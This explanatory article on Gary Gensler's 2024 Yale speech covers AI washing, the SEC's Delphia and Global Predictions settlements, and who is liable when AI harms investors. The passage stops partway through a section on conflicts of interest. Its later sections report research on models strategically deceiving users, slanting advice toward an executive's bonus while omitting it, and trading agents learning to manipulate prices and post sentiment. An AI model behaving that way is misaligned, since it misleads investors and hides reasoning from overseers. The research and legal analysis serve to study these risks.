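# Gary Gensler's 2024 Yale speech "AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law"

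## What did Gensler say at Yale, and what legal weight did it have?

On 13 February 2024 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) at Yale Law School. The SEC regulates the US markets for shares, bonds and other securities. Gensler's main argument was that securities law already applies to AI. Companies that raise money from the public must tell the truth about how they use the technology, and financial firms that deploy an AI model must make sure it complies with the law. He warned against "AI washing", which means making false or misleading claims to investors or clients about one's use of AI. He also argued that thousands of financial institutions could come to rely on a handful of AI models, which could contribute to a future financial crisis.

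The audience was mostly law students, with some faculty. The SEC's public notice of the event, *Regulating AI* (2024), listed 35 minutes for his remarks and a question session. The SEC later published the prepared text as *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*. Quotations in press reports suggest that Gensler sometimes departed from it.

### The SEC and the law it enforces

The SEC dates from 1934, five years after the Wall Street crash. Its mission is to protect investors, help companies raise capital, and keep markets fair, orderly and efficient. Gensler's speech concerned three kinds of business under its oversight:

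- Issuers are companies that sell their own shares or bonds to investors.
- Investment advisers are people or firms that clients pay for advice on investments, with a legal duty to put the client's interest first.
- Broker-dealers trade securities for customers or on their own account.

In June 2024 testimony, Gensler (2024) counted about 7,400 issuers that file regular public reports, more than 15,400 investment advisers and more than 3,300 broker-dealers. The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) lists more than 15,900 advisers.

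The SEC does not decide whether an investment is a good one. Hazen (2022) explains in *Federal Securities Law*, a guide for federal judges, that the statutes rest on full disclosure, so investors get the information and make up their own minds. Gensler called this "merit neutral." The SEC staff who check company filings likewise do not assess whether an investment suits anyone, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). A company with a hopeless AI product may therefore sell shares to the public if it describes the product honestly.

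Under such a system, how much a false statement matters depends on whether it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would take it into account. If a fund manager falsely claims that a chatbot drafts the firm's newsletter, few investors would care. But a false claim that an AI model picks the fund's stocks is probably material, because people may have bought into the fund for that reason.

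The law also differs in what the SEC must prove about the accused person's state of mind. Gensler went through this at Yale because an AI model complicates it, and the three standards are easiest to see through examples:

- **Strict liability** needs no proof of intent or carelessness. A start-up sells shares to the public without registering the offering, in the honest but wrong belief that an exemption applies. It has still broken the law. Gensler gave the unregistered offering as his example too.
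- **Negligence** is failure to take reasonable care. An adviser advertises that its software analyses clients' spending data, and nobody at the firm asks the engineers whether it does. The adviser believed the claim, but a careful firm would have checked.
- **Scienter** is intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. The adviser knows that the software does not exist and advertises it anyway.

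Gensler told the students that many of the main anti-fraud provisions require some form of intent or at least negligence. A court would not recognise either in software, so it would examine the people who chose to use it.

### Why the speech bound nobody

The president appoints the SEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent and designates one as chair. No more than three may belong to the same party. The Commission votes on rules, settlements and whether to bring enforcement actions (Supple and Kernisky, *Low Tide at the SEC*, 2026). A speech by the chair does not adopt a rule, approve a settlement or authorize an enforcement action.

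Gensler opened with the customary disclaimer that he was speaking only for himself, not for his fellow commissioners or the staff. The disclaimer mattered because listeners could not assume that his colleagues agreed with him about AI. He led a divided Commission of three Democrats and two Republicans, and InvestmentNews' *A legacy of wins built one vote at a time* (2023) reported that it had advanced many rule proposals by 3-2 votes.

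According to the National Law Review's *SEC Chairman Clayton Issues Statement About SEC Staff Views*, Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC under the first Trump administration, wrote in September 2018 that staff communications, including speeches, create no enforceable rights or obligations. The law firm Davis Polk quoted him as adding that "the Commission and only the Commission" adopts rules with the force of law. Clayton was writing about staff, and Gensler, as chair, was a commissioner, but a chair could not adopt a rule alone in 2024 either.

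That has since become less certain. Behar (2026), in *A one-person quorum*, an opinion piece critical of the agency, described a rule change that lets a single commissioner act for the whole SEC. By then the Commission had shrunk from three members to two, Paul Atkins, the current chair, and Mark Uyeda, who issued a *Statement on Departure of Commissioner Hester Peirce* (2026) on 1 October. On 12 November President Trump sent the Senate nominations for empty seats (Almazora, 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats*). Even a lone commissioner could not make a rule by giving a speech at a law school, because making a rule requires a formal step.

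Firms did have to obey the law that Gensler described, most of which was decades old. An adviser who lied to clients about its AI was as liable before the speech as after it. Other parts of the speech carried less legal weight. On conflicts of interest, Gensler cited a rule that the SEC had proposed in 2023 but had not adopted, and on financial stability he was asking for policies that nobody had yet written.

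Firms' lawyers could still use the speech as a signal of what the agency was watching. On 18 March 2024, less than five weeks later, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Such cases usually take much longer than five weeks to build, so Gensler was probably describing an interest his enforcement staff already had.

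### The speech in outline

Gensler defined AI broadly, as the use of math, data and computational power to find patterns and make predictions. This definition covers chatbots, text prediction on phones and the software the Postal Service uses to predict addresses. He expected large efficiency gains across the economy, and in finance he hoped for better service and wider access to products. Firms were already using AI in call centers, account openings, compliance programs and trading algorithms.

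He then named general problems that predate AI but that AI makes worse. People often cannot explain why a model reached a decision. Models can be biased because their data may reflect historical bias. They can also be wrong, including when they hallucinate, which means they produce false output stated as fact.

Gensler's first specifically financial topic was system-wide risk, which he illustrated with the 2013 film *Her*. In the film, a man falls in love with Samantha, a virtual assistant, and later discovers that she is also talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler asked his audience to replace Samantha with a base model, meaning a general AI model on which many other firms build applications, and the 8,316 people with financial institutions. If the institutions all took the same signal from the same model, they might all make the same mistake. Economists call such common dependence a monoculture.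 Gensler thought the remedy would have to include macroprudential policy, meaning rules aimed at the stability of the whole financial system rather than of single firms.

The film makes the dependence easy to picture because each user believes the relationship is private. But the story and its figure of 8,316 are fictional, so they aren't evidence that finance will develop the same dependence. Gensler's evidence was the concentration of other technology markets: one leading search engine, one leading retail platform and three leading cloud providers.

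He then turned to the conduct of individual firms, starting with deception and manipulation. He sorted the harm an algorithm does by how far its users could have predicted it, an approach he borrowed from Kara Stein, a former SEC commissioner, and her coauthor Robin Feldman. He argued that people who deploy a model must have guardrails, meaning the limits, tests, monitoring and governance that keep it within the law.

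Gensler then turned to AI washing, which he illustrated with *The Music Man*. In it, "Professor" Harold Hill, a traveling salesman, cons the residents of a small Iowa town into buying musical instruments for their children. Gensler compared Hill to the people who make false claims whenever a new technology excites investors. The comparison supports his legal argument fairly well, because Hill is using an old kind of fraud to sell goods that are new to the town, and a law against fraud does not need rewriting for each new product. He added a closer parallel from the horror film *M3GAN*, in which a robotics company shows investors an AI-powered toy without telling them that its own scientist knows the AI is incomplete.

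His last two topics concerned advice. Lawyers had already filed briefs citing cases that an AI model had made up, and Gensler asked why a broker's model could not also make up an unsuitable recommendation. He then turned to conflicts of interest, which arise when a firm sets its software to serve the firm's revenue as well as the customer. As an example, he said that his mother had dressed his identical twin in red and him in green, and that today he might not react so well to green prompts. An investment app could detect this and choose its colors to suit him, and he would not know whether the choice was meant to help him decide or to increase the firm's profits.

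Gensler mentioned more than a dozen films. Intelligize's *Top Four Artificial Intelligence Risks on SEC's Radar*, a commentary for securities lawyers, suggested that the style may have confused listeners used to drier legal speeches.

### Gensler's earlier warnings

Much of this was familiar to people who followed the SEC. Gensler (2023) had covered the same general problems, conflicts of interest and fear of a crisis that starts with a shared model in *"Isaac Newton to AI" Remarks before the National Press Club* on 17 July 2023, and had already used the line "fraud is fraud". But that speech had only one sentence on corporate claims about AI, a reminder that material disclosures must be accurate, and did not use the term AI washing. He gave the subject its own section in the Yale speech.

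The term "AI washing" had appeared in between. On 5 December 2023, Gensler took questions at an online event held by The Messenger, a news outlet. When asked whether small companies that hype their AI products might be close to misrepresentation, he replied "don't do it", according to Nelson (2023) in *SEC's Gensler talks about 'AI washing,' related financial risks*. Gensler compared the practice to greenwashing, in which a business overstates its environmental record. The Wall Street Journal reported the remark, and PYMNTS's *SEC Chair Gensler Cautions Companies Against Inflating Their AI Claims* repeated it from the Journal.

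The SEC's investor education office then warned the public about AI and investment fraud in a joint alert dated 25 January 2024 (NASAA, 2024). It issued the alert with the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial regulators, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which broker-dealers regulate themselves. The alert, which FINRA published as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, deals mostly with outright scams: unregistered platforms that claim their trading systems cannot lose, promoters who talk up a small company's AI to sell their own shares at a higher price, and fraudsters who clone a relative's voice. It also advises investors not to rely solely on AI-generated information. Like the speech, the alert has no legal force, as its closing disclaimer states. Gensler cited it at Yale, but he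 was addressing future lawyers, whose clients would mostly be legitimate companies tempted to exaggerate.

### How the press reported it

Press reports emphasized different parts of the speech. Bloomberg's *Beware 'AI washing,' SEC chief Gensler warns publicly traded companies* (Beyoud, 2024) led with corporate claims about AI, which it said had become pressing because more than 40% of S&P 500 companies had discussed AI in their annual reports. Nextgov's *SEC chair* (2024) led with the point that existing law could govern AI. In remarks it quoted, Gensler described materiality more loosely than in his written text. He said a company that discusses AI on its earnings calls or at length with its board should ask itself whether the matter is "maybe" material and whether it should tell the public. That remark gives lawyers a question to consider, but the legal test remains what a reasonable investor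 would take into account.

The most dramatic headline was Law360's *SEC's Gensler Promises 'War' On AI Fraud* (2024). Gensler was quoting Joseph Kennedy, the SEC's first chair, who promised to "make war without quarter" on people who sell securities by "fraud or misrepresentation". That wording, from Gensler's prepared text, matches Kennedy's speech at the National Press Club on 25 July 1934, *Address of Hon. Joseph P. Kennedy, Chairman of Securities and Exchange Commission* (Kennedy, 1934). Law360 has Gensler say "fraud and manipulation" instead, so either he changed the words as he spoke or the reporter misheard him. The difference is small but has some bearing on AI, because AI washing consists of misrepresentation, while manipulation usually refers to rigging prices or trades.

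The headline also makes both men sound tougher than they were. Kennedy spent most of his speech reassuring business, and said the Commission would not "sit as a prosecutor" hoping for guilty verdicts. Gensler ended by describing the SEC's role in letting companies and investors benefit from AI while guarding against its risks. Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, noted the positive ending the next day.

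Several audience questions concerned the SEC's proposal to make companies disclose climate risks, which led Gensler to discuss the courts. He said opponents had sued over six of the 34 rules adopted under his leadership, and judges had so far overturned one. He expected the courts' view of what agencies may do to keep shifting, and wondered where they would stand in 2025 and 2026.

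## What counts as AI washing, and what did the SEC punish in March 2024?

AI washing is not a legal term. To punish a false claim about AI, the SEC has to show that it breaks an existing rule, and much of Gensler's advice at Yale concerned how to avoid that. He spoke first to issuers. In the prepared text that the SEC published, he asked four things of them beyond telling the truth:

- Have a reasonable basis for claims about the company's prospects, and tell investors what that basis is. Gensler cited Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what company filings contain. If a company predicts that AI will halve its costs, it should be able to explain where the figure comes from.
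- Describe the company's own risks. "AI may disrupt our industry" could appear in anyone's annual report. A company whose customer service runs on one supplier's model could tell investors what happens if that supplier raises its prices.
- Explain what the company means by "AI", including where it uses the technology and whether it built the model or bought it.
- Check whether AI is material if it comes up on earnings calls or at length with the board.

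Gensler told investment advisers and broker-dealers not to say they use an AI model when they don't, or that they use it in a particular way when they don't. A firm that uses a real AI model can therefore still be AI washing if it misdescribes what the model does, which was the deciding issue in the Delphia case.

### The three rules behind the cases

The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and two rules made under it.

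Section 206(2) of the Act prohibits conduct that operates as a fraud on clients or prospective clients. Negligence is enough to violate it, so a post on LexBlog described the charge against Delphia as "negligent fraud". Neither firm was charged under Section 206(1), which requires scienter.

The Marketing Rule bars advisers from making untrue statements of material fact in advertisements and requires them to have reason to believe they can back up their material claims if the SEC asks. It also restricts testimonials and hypothetical performance, meaning returns that no actual client earned. The SEC overhauled the rule in 2020, according to *SEC Marketing Rule*, a briefing for financial technology companies by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson.

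The Compliance Rule requires an adviser to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, so the absence of proper checks is itself a violation. If a firm publishes a false advertisement and nobody there was responsible for confirming that its advertisements were true, the firm may have broken both the Compliance Rule and the Marketing Rule.

### Delphia

Delphia was a Toronto company whose US subsidiary ran a robo-adviser, a service that uses software to manage clients' portfolios. Delphia's selling point was that clients would connect their social media and bank accounts, and its algorithms would use this personal data to choose better investments. Two law firms' client alerts set out the SEC's findings in detail: Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement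 Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around “AI Washing”* (2024).

Delphia first made the claims in August 2019 in its brochure, a document that advisers file with the SEC and give to clients. In December 2019 the firm added in a press release that it used machine learning to analyze its members' collective data and make "intelligent investment decisions." From November 2020 it told clients on its website that their data made Delphia's AI smarter, so it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big."

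SEC examiners, who inspect advisers' records and practices, asked Delphia about these statements. In July 2021 the firm admitted that it had not used any client data and had no algorithm that could use it.

Delphia corrected the brochure the next month. The SEC regarded the use of client data as a core part of the service, but Delphia did not mention the correction in the brochure's summary of material changes, where a returning client would be most likely to see it. In October 2021 the firm told the examiners it would review all its marketing and correct anything false.

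It missed a lot. In 2021 and 2022 Delphia sent new clients emails saying their data was helping to train its algorithm. In November 2022 it issued a press release saying its algorithms combined members' data with commercial data to make predictions up to two years ahead. The website claim stayed up until August 2023, more than two years after the admission. Meanwhile the firm had truthfully told certain investors that it wasn't using client data because it had not yet collected enough to be useful.

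The SEC blamed Delphia's poor internal controls. Mayer Brown reported that several employees and consultants helped approve advertisements, but Delphia never defined their responsibilities and had no social media policy. As a result, it could correct a claim in one document while other people kept publishing the old version. According to Crowell & Moring, the SEC also found the claims material because Delphia had told clients that its algorithms were a key difference between it and other advisers.

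Delphia agreed to a $225,000 penalty, a censure and an order not to violate the same provisions again. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Brownell (2024) reported in *SEC’s AI washing charges ‘a marketing stunt’*, an article for the Canadian business news site The Logic, that the firm had already closed its investing business in December 2023. Before closing, it managed about $187 million in the United States, of which only about $7 million came from individual (retail) investors. Womble Bond Dickinson put the number of retail accounts at more than 29,000. If both figures describe the same period, the average account held about $240. The people who saw the false advertisements therefore probably had little money at stake with Delphia, although the firm had also asked them for their personal data.

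### Global Predictions

Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, registered with the SEC in August 2023, the month Delphia's false claims ended. Its online platform, PortfolioPilot, recommends how clients should divide their money among investments. Clients can get these recommendations through a chatbot, but Mayer Brown noted that the chatbot doesn't generate them.

The firm called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not produce documents to support the claim. It also advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" that the SEC found it did not provide.

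Several of the other violations had little or nothing to do with AI. Accounting Today's *SEC charges advisors over misleading AI claims* and Mayer Brown described these:

- The firm advertised tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill. It said the service could save users thousands of dollars, but it offered no such service.
- It said its models beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34% and had no documents to show it.
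- It published testimonials without disclosing that two of the people had outside business ties to the chief executive and a third was a close relative.
- It displayed hypothetical performance on its public website without the required disclosures.
- Its contract said that it did not give investment advice, which was the service it sold. The contract also contained a "hedge clause" that claimed to free the firm from all liability. The SEC objected that clients might believe the clause and give up legal rights that they could not in fact sign away.

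The firm also claimed more than $6 billion of assets on its platform, but its regulatory filing reported no assets under management. Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* described this as a claim to manage $6 billion, though the wording Mayer Brown gave, "on its platform", is less definite. PortfolioPilot let users link accounts they held elsewhere, so the figure may have counted money the firm could see but did not manage. A reader of the website could easily have missed the difference.

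Like Delphia, Global Predictions agreed to a censure and the same kind of order without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to pay a $175,000 penalty. Its chief executive, Alexander Harmsen, told Brownell that the firm had cooperated fully and clarified its marketing. Because a single penalty covered all the violations, nobody can tell how much of it was for AI washing. An adviser that published only the two AI claims might have paid much less, or the SEC might not have pursued it.

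### Were these the first AI-washing cases?

At least three cases involving lies to investors about AI came before the SEC's March 2024 actions. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing* presented the March actions as the first, and *The First Real Test*, a 2026 survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, called them the earliest of the SEC's AI-related actions. The SEC's own announcement did not call them the first.

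Gensler cited one of them in a footnote to the Yale speech. In July 2023 the SEC sued Mina Tadrus. The SEC's *Mina Tadrus; Tadrus Capital LLC* (2023) alleges that he raised more than $5 million. Gorman, a securities lawyer, reported on his blog that Tadrus promised investors his fund would use "artificial intelligence-based high-frequency trading models" and pay returns of 18% or 30% a year. The fund was a Ponzi scheme, in which the organizer pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Tadrus later received a 30-month prison sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *Founder of Purported Artificial Intelligence-Powered Hedge Fund Sentenced to 30 Months*.

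On 2 February 2024, eleven days before the speech, the SEC (2024) announced a settlement with Brian Sewell and his company, Rockwell Capital Management. Sewell had persuaded 15 students of his online cryptocurrency course to put $1.2 million into a hedge fund that would supposedly use AI, but he never launched the fund. Accounting Today also described a 2021 case in which a mother and son raised more than $12 million by telling investors about an "artificial intelligence supercomputer".

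All three schemes used claims about AI to get people's money for something that did not exist. Delphia and Global Predictions had real services and clients, and the SEC objected to how they described those services. Mayer Brown worded its description more carefully than the others, calling the cases the SEC's "first explicit AI-related actions against investment advisers." Even that description depends on the word "explicit", because the charges against Tadrus also included section 206(2). The March 2024 cases could fairly be called the first against working advisory businesses mainly for exaggerating their use of AI, but the SEC had already acted against someone who lied about using it.

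### Did the speech lead to the cases?

The penalties followed "months of warnings" by senior SEC officials, as Compliance Week reported, but that sequence does not show that the firms ignored the warnings. Delphia's false statements ended in August 2023, before Gensler first used the term "AI washing" publicly that December.

The speech almost certainly did not set off the investigations either. Delphia made its admission to examiners in July 2021, and Brownell reported that the firm closed its investing business two months before the speech, while the SEC was investigating it. The Global Predictions case moved faster, since the firm had been registered for only seven months when it settled. But the SEC had already begun asking advisers about their use of AI in late 2023, according to Mayer Brown.

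The speech more likely influenced Gensler's statement on the settlements than the other way around. The statement reused lines from Yale almost unchanged, including one about new technologies creating "buzz from investors as well as false claims". It seems likely that he already knew about the two cases when he spoke, though nobody has confirmed this. If he did, the speech prepared the audience for them.

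### Was it "a marketing stunt"?

Four days after the announcement, Delphia's chief executive, Andrew Peek, answered a question about it on the company's Discord chat server, calling the SEC's press release "more of a marketing stunt". According to Brownell, Peek conceded that Delphia "mistakenly had some marketing sentences" suggesting that it used customers' data. But he said the company was running "state-of-the-art machine learning models" to forecast the finances of hundreds of companies, and was researching how to improve them with purchased consumer data. He added that, as the settlement required, he was not denying the SEC's allegations.

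His complaint has some basis in the way the SEC publicized the case. In the press release, the SEC (2024) said that Delphia lacked "the AI and machine learning capabilities that it claimed." In the order, which Accounting Today quoted, the SEC said more narrowly that the statements were false because Delphia "had not developed the represented capabilities". The two sentences are consistent with each other and with Peek's account, since Delphia had advertised AI that learned from client data and never built it. But a hurried reader of the press release could conclude that Delphia had no AI at all. Accounting Today opened its report by saying that neither firm used the technology.

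Lawyers also described the order differently. Latham & Watkins wrote that Delphia may have intended to use AI and machine learning to inform its algorithm but never did so, which is hard to reconcile with Peek's account. Womble Bond Dickinson said that Delphia did use algorithms to manage portfolios but never applied AI to client data. The firm considered both settlements "garden variety inaccurate disclosure cases" that the SEC had presented as AI cases.

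That seems the best description of Delphia, though it doesn't help Peek much. Delphia made its claims over four years, some in a regulatory filing and many after it had told examiners they were untrue, so "some marketing sentences" is a poor summary. The claims also concerned the main reason for choosing Delphia over a cheaper robo-adviser. The SEC clearly wanted publicity, since it announced two small settlements with quotations from both its chair and its enforcement director, but wanting publicity doesn't make a case unsound.

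The more serious weakness is that the SEC did not define AI when it announced the cases. Gensler had said at Yale that companies might need to define the term for investors, and his own definition was broad enough to cover almost any forecasting software. The missing definition hardly matters for Delphia, because client data did not go into the algorithm, whether or not the algorithm was AI. It matters more for Global Predictions. Its platform used algorithms to recommend investments, but according to Davis Polk, the SEC alleged that it did not use AI to do so. Other advisers cannot tell from the settlement how sophisticated a forecasting model must be before they may call it AI. It is safer to describe the method, for example "a statistical model that estimates next year's returns from past prices", without calling it AI.

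### What followed

The next important case was against a listed company, as Gensler's enforcement director had warned might happen. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that the company had misled investors in two ways (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on another company's AI, which Presto called "our technology". Presto then introduced its own version and said this eliminated human order taking, but workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. With an improved version in 2023, they still entered about 70%.

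The Presto case illustrates Gensler's advice to say whether a model comes from the company or a supplier. The SEC's charges included a violation of section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which, like section 206(2), requires only negligence. But some executives knew about the problem. One wrote in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company nevertheless paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. The blog also cited a securities lawyer who thought this was probably the first AI-washing action against a company that files public reports.

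The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is much more severe. He raised more than $40 million by saying that Nate's AI completed purchases without human help. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary, the government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders. In April 2025, the SEC sued him for fraud and prosecutors indicted him on the same day. He pleaded not guilty, and both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026. If the case reaches a verdict, it could be the first real test of these theories in court, because firms such as Delphia settled without contesting the SEC's claims.

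The cases have continued under Atkins. In August 2026 the founder of GenesisAI, a start-up that planned an online marketplace for AI models, agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and return another $50,000 plus interest. The company had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, partly by projecting revenue of up to $250 million. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the marketplace was never commercially viable and the projections had no reasonable basis, which is the test Gensler gave for claims about a company's prospects. The SEC also charged the founder personally, whereas the March 2024 orders named only firms. In April 2026 federal prosecutors unsealed charges against two former executives of iLearningEngines, which marketed AI-driven education, although such cases can rest on conventional accounting fraud, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals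 AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

Guidance for companies has stayed close to what Gensler said at Yale, and none of it is binding. In June 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, issued a staff statement that touched on AI. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), the staff would consider whether companies described their own risks and had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. Gerding (2024) wrote in *The State of Disclosure Review* that the statement had no legal force and created no new obligations.

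On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee went further, recommending that issuers define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its effects on internal operations and on consumers where these are material, according to EconoTimes. The committee can only advise, so companies can still leave the term undefined as long as they do not mislead anyone.

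The total number of cases the SEC brought fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). But its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported that investors feared an AI bubble and were worried about circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. Woodcock said his main concern was that companies accurately disclose material information, and that where they do not, "enforcement will be present". The report did not name any company under examination.

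## Who is responsible when an AI model harms investors?

In the AI-washing cases, people made false statements about AI. At Yale, Gensler also considered cases where a firm describes its model truthfully but the model does something that would be illegal if a person did it. He argued that the people who deploy the model are responsible, because a court can look for intent or carelessness only in them.

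Scholars whom Gensler cited agree that the model itself cannot be at fault. *AI Governance in the Financial Industry* (Feldman and Stein, 2022) says that AI does not "have intent" and therefore cannot form scienter. *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (Fletcher and Le, 2022) says that AI can no more be held accountable than a telephone can, so responsibility must fall on the people who develop or deploy it. Gensler spoke only about deployers, which leaves out the supplier's role when a financial firm gets its model from another company, as many do. An adviser can test a rented chatbot's answers but may know little about how the supplier trained it.

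### Three kinds of harm

The three categories of harm that Gensler borrowed from Feldman and Stein are:

- **Programmable harm** occurs when someone sets up an algorithm to manipulate or defraud the public. Gensler said simply that this is fraud.
- **Predictable harm** occurs when someone deploys a model despite risks they could have foreseen. Gensler would ask whether they knowingly or recklessly disregarded those risks, and whether they acted reasonably.
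- **Unpredictable harm** is harm that the people who deployed the model could not have foreseen.

Suppose an investment advisory firm uses a model to trade for its clients and for its own account. Clients' orders for a company's stock add up to 100,000 shares. The model first buys 10,000 shares for the firm at $20.00. The clients' orders then push the price up to $20.20, and the model sells the firm's shares for a profit of $2,000. This is front-running, which Gensler said firms must make sure their models don't do. Whether the firm has committed fraud depends on how the model came to front-run its clients.

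In the programmable version, the owner told an engineer to make the model buy for the firm first. The SEC would have to prove that the firm designed the model to do this, and the code and the owner's emails would probably suffice. The owner acted with scienter, and using software to place the trades is no defense.

In the predictable version, the firm set the model to maximize the firm's trading profit and gave it access to client orders before they reached the market, but nobody instructed it to front-run. The SEC would have to prove that a careful firm would have noticed the danger. If the owner ignored an employee's warning, the SEC could argue recklessness and therefore scienter. If nobody at the firm considered the danger, the SEC might prove only negligence. That would be enough under section 206(2), which the SEC used against Delphia, but not under provisions that require scienter.

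In the unpredictable version, the firm hid client orders from the model and tested it for front-running before launch. But the firm's servers slowed slightly when a large client order was waiting, and the model learned to buy whenever that happened. The SEC could prove that the clients overpaid, but it would have much more trouble proving that anyone intended this or was careless.

Whether the harm was predictable depends on what the firm had to foresee. Hardly anyone would have thought of the servers, but front-running is a well-known danger. If the firm had compared the times of its own purchases with those of its clients each day, it would have caught the problem without knowing the cause. A court might therefore decide that the firm was negligent after all. Once the firm has discovered the pattern, it can't call any further front-running unpredictable.

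Rane (2026) proposes questions to help courts decide whether an AI system's behavior was reasonably foreseeable. The questions include whether unpredictable behavior could cause serious harm where the system is used, and whether a human can override the system. A model that trades with clients' money could cause serious harm, so a court following this approach would probably expect more than one round of tests before launch.

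### What guardrails should a firm have?

In the text that the SEC published, Gensler listed questions about a firm's guardrails:

- Do they take account of current law, including the rules on front-running, fraud, investment advice and spoofing (placing fake orders to mislead other traders)?
- Did the firm test the model before deploying it, and how?
- Has it continued to test and monitor the model?
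- Does it have a governance plan, and has it updated the guardrails as regulations, market conditions and disclosures changed?
- Do the guardrails allow for the fact that models are hard to explain, sometimes hallucinate and may strategically deceive users?

These questions are practical because a firm that took precautions should have records to prove it. But Gensler didn't say how much testing is enough, so a firm could answer every question and still not know whether a court would find its precautions reasonable.

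Gensler also anticipated the excuse that a model changed after the firm approved it. He said that even a firm deploying HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would know that it learns and adapts, so the firm would still have to provide guardrails. This is a good answer to a firm that stops checking its model after launch. But it doesn't make a firm liable for every unexpected thing its model does, because the firm can know that the model will change without knowing how.

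To support his warning about deception, Gensler cited a 2023 technical report by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, who found that large language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. Researchers have since run other experiments on financial misconduct by models.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut its research or marketing budget. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some runs the company was on course to miss the target by $30,000, and a large enough cut would close the gap. The researchers told the model it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and always instructed it to be objective.

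When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor. The difference is modest, and if reporting to the chief executive had no effect, chance would produce one that large about one time in 15. The evidence was stronger when So and Imas compared the chief executive's models with the board's and auditor's models combined. Three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they worked for the chief executive. Some of the eight were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the newest ones may behave differently.

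In one run, a model calculated in its written reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It then recommended the cut to the chief executive without mentioning the bonus. As So and Imas warn, this doesn't establish why the model left it out. The omission still matters for a firm's guardrails, because anyone who reviewed only the final recommendation would not have known that the model's reasoning mentioned the bonus.

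*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes other experiments, in which researchers trained trading algorithms only to maximize profit in a simulated market. Each algorithm held a contract whose value depended on the average price of trades. The algorithms learned to trade heavily at a loss because this moved the average price and made the contract more valuable. For example, an algorithm might lose $10,000 by overpaying for shares but gain $50,000 on the contract. Nobody had told the algorithms to manipulate the price, and two different training methods produced the same behavior.

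In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent control over the tone of social media posts that a language model wrote for it. A second simulated trader bought and sold according to the tone of the posts. The first agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating that tone, although its only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio. Byrd designed the second trader to treat the posts as reliable, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well this would work on real investors.

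These were simulations, so they can't show how often such behavior occurs in real markets. But because of them, a firm that trains a model purely to make money, without limits on how, would now find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected manipulation.

### Hallucinated advice

Gensler sounded stricter about investment advice. He said that brokers and advisers who use a model "must ensure" that its recommendations are not based on a hallucination or inaccurate information. Taken literally, that does not excuse honest mistakes. Under a negligence standard, a firm that carefully checked its model's advice might have a defense even if it missed one invented figure. Gensler did not say whether he meant the literal requirement or a negligence standard.

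Suppose a firm's model recommends a fund to a client who may need her money soon, and the recommendation states that she can withdraw it at any time. The fund actually locks up investors' money for five years. The firm could have prevented this error by taking the withdrawal terms from the fund's documents instead of letting the model supply them.

Checking facts wouldn't catch all bad advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of language models as financial advisers, found that their recommendations depended mainly on how much risk clients said they were willing to take, and much less on how much they could afford to lose. A retiree who enjoys risk but needs her savings next year might get an aggressive portfolio, even if every fact in the recommendation is true. Letting the models search the web helped somewhat. The study left open whether they would do better if they could question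 clients first, as a good human adviser does.

### Conflicts of interest and the rule the SEC withdrew

A model can also give accurate information and still favor the firm. Gensler traced this to the "optimization function," the quantity the software tries to maximize. Suppose a trading app scores each possible notification by adding the customer's expected gain to the firm's expected revenue. A notification that costs the customer $5 and earns the firm $8 scores $3, so the app sends it. If the app counted only the customer's interest, the score would be minus $5 and the app wouldn't send it.

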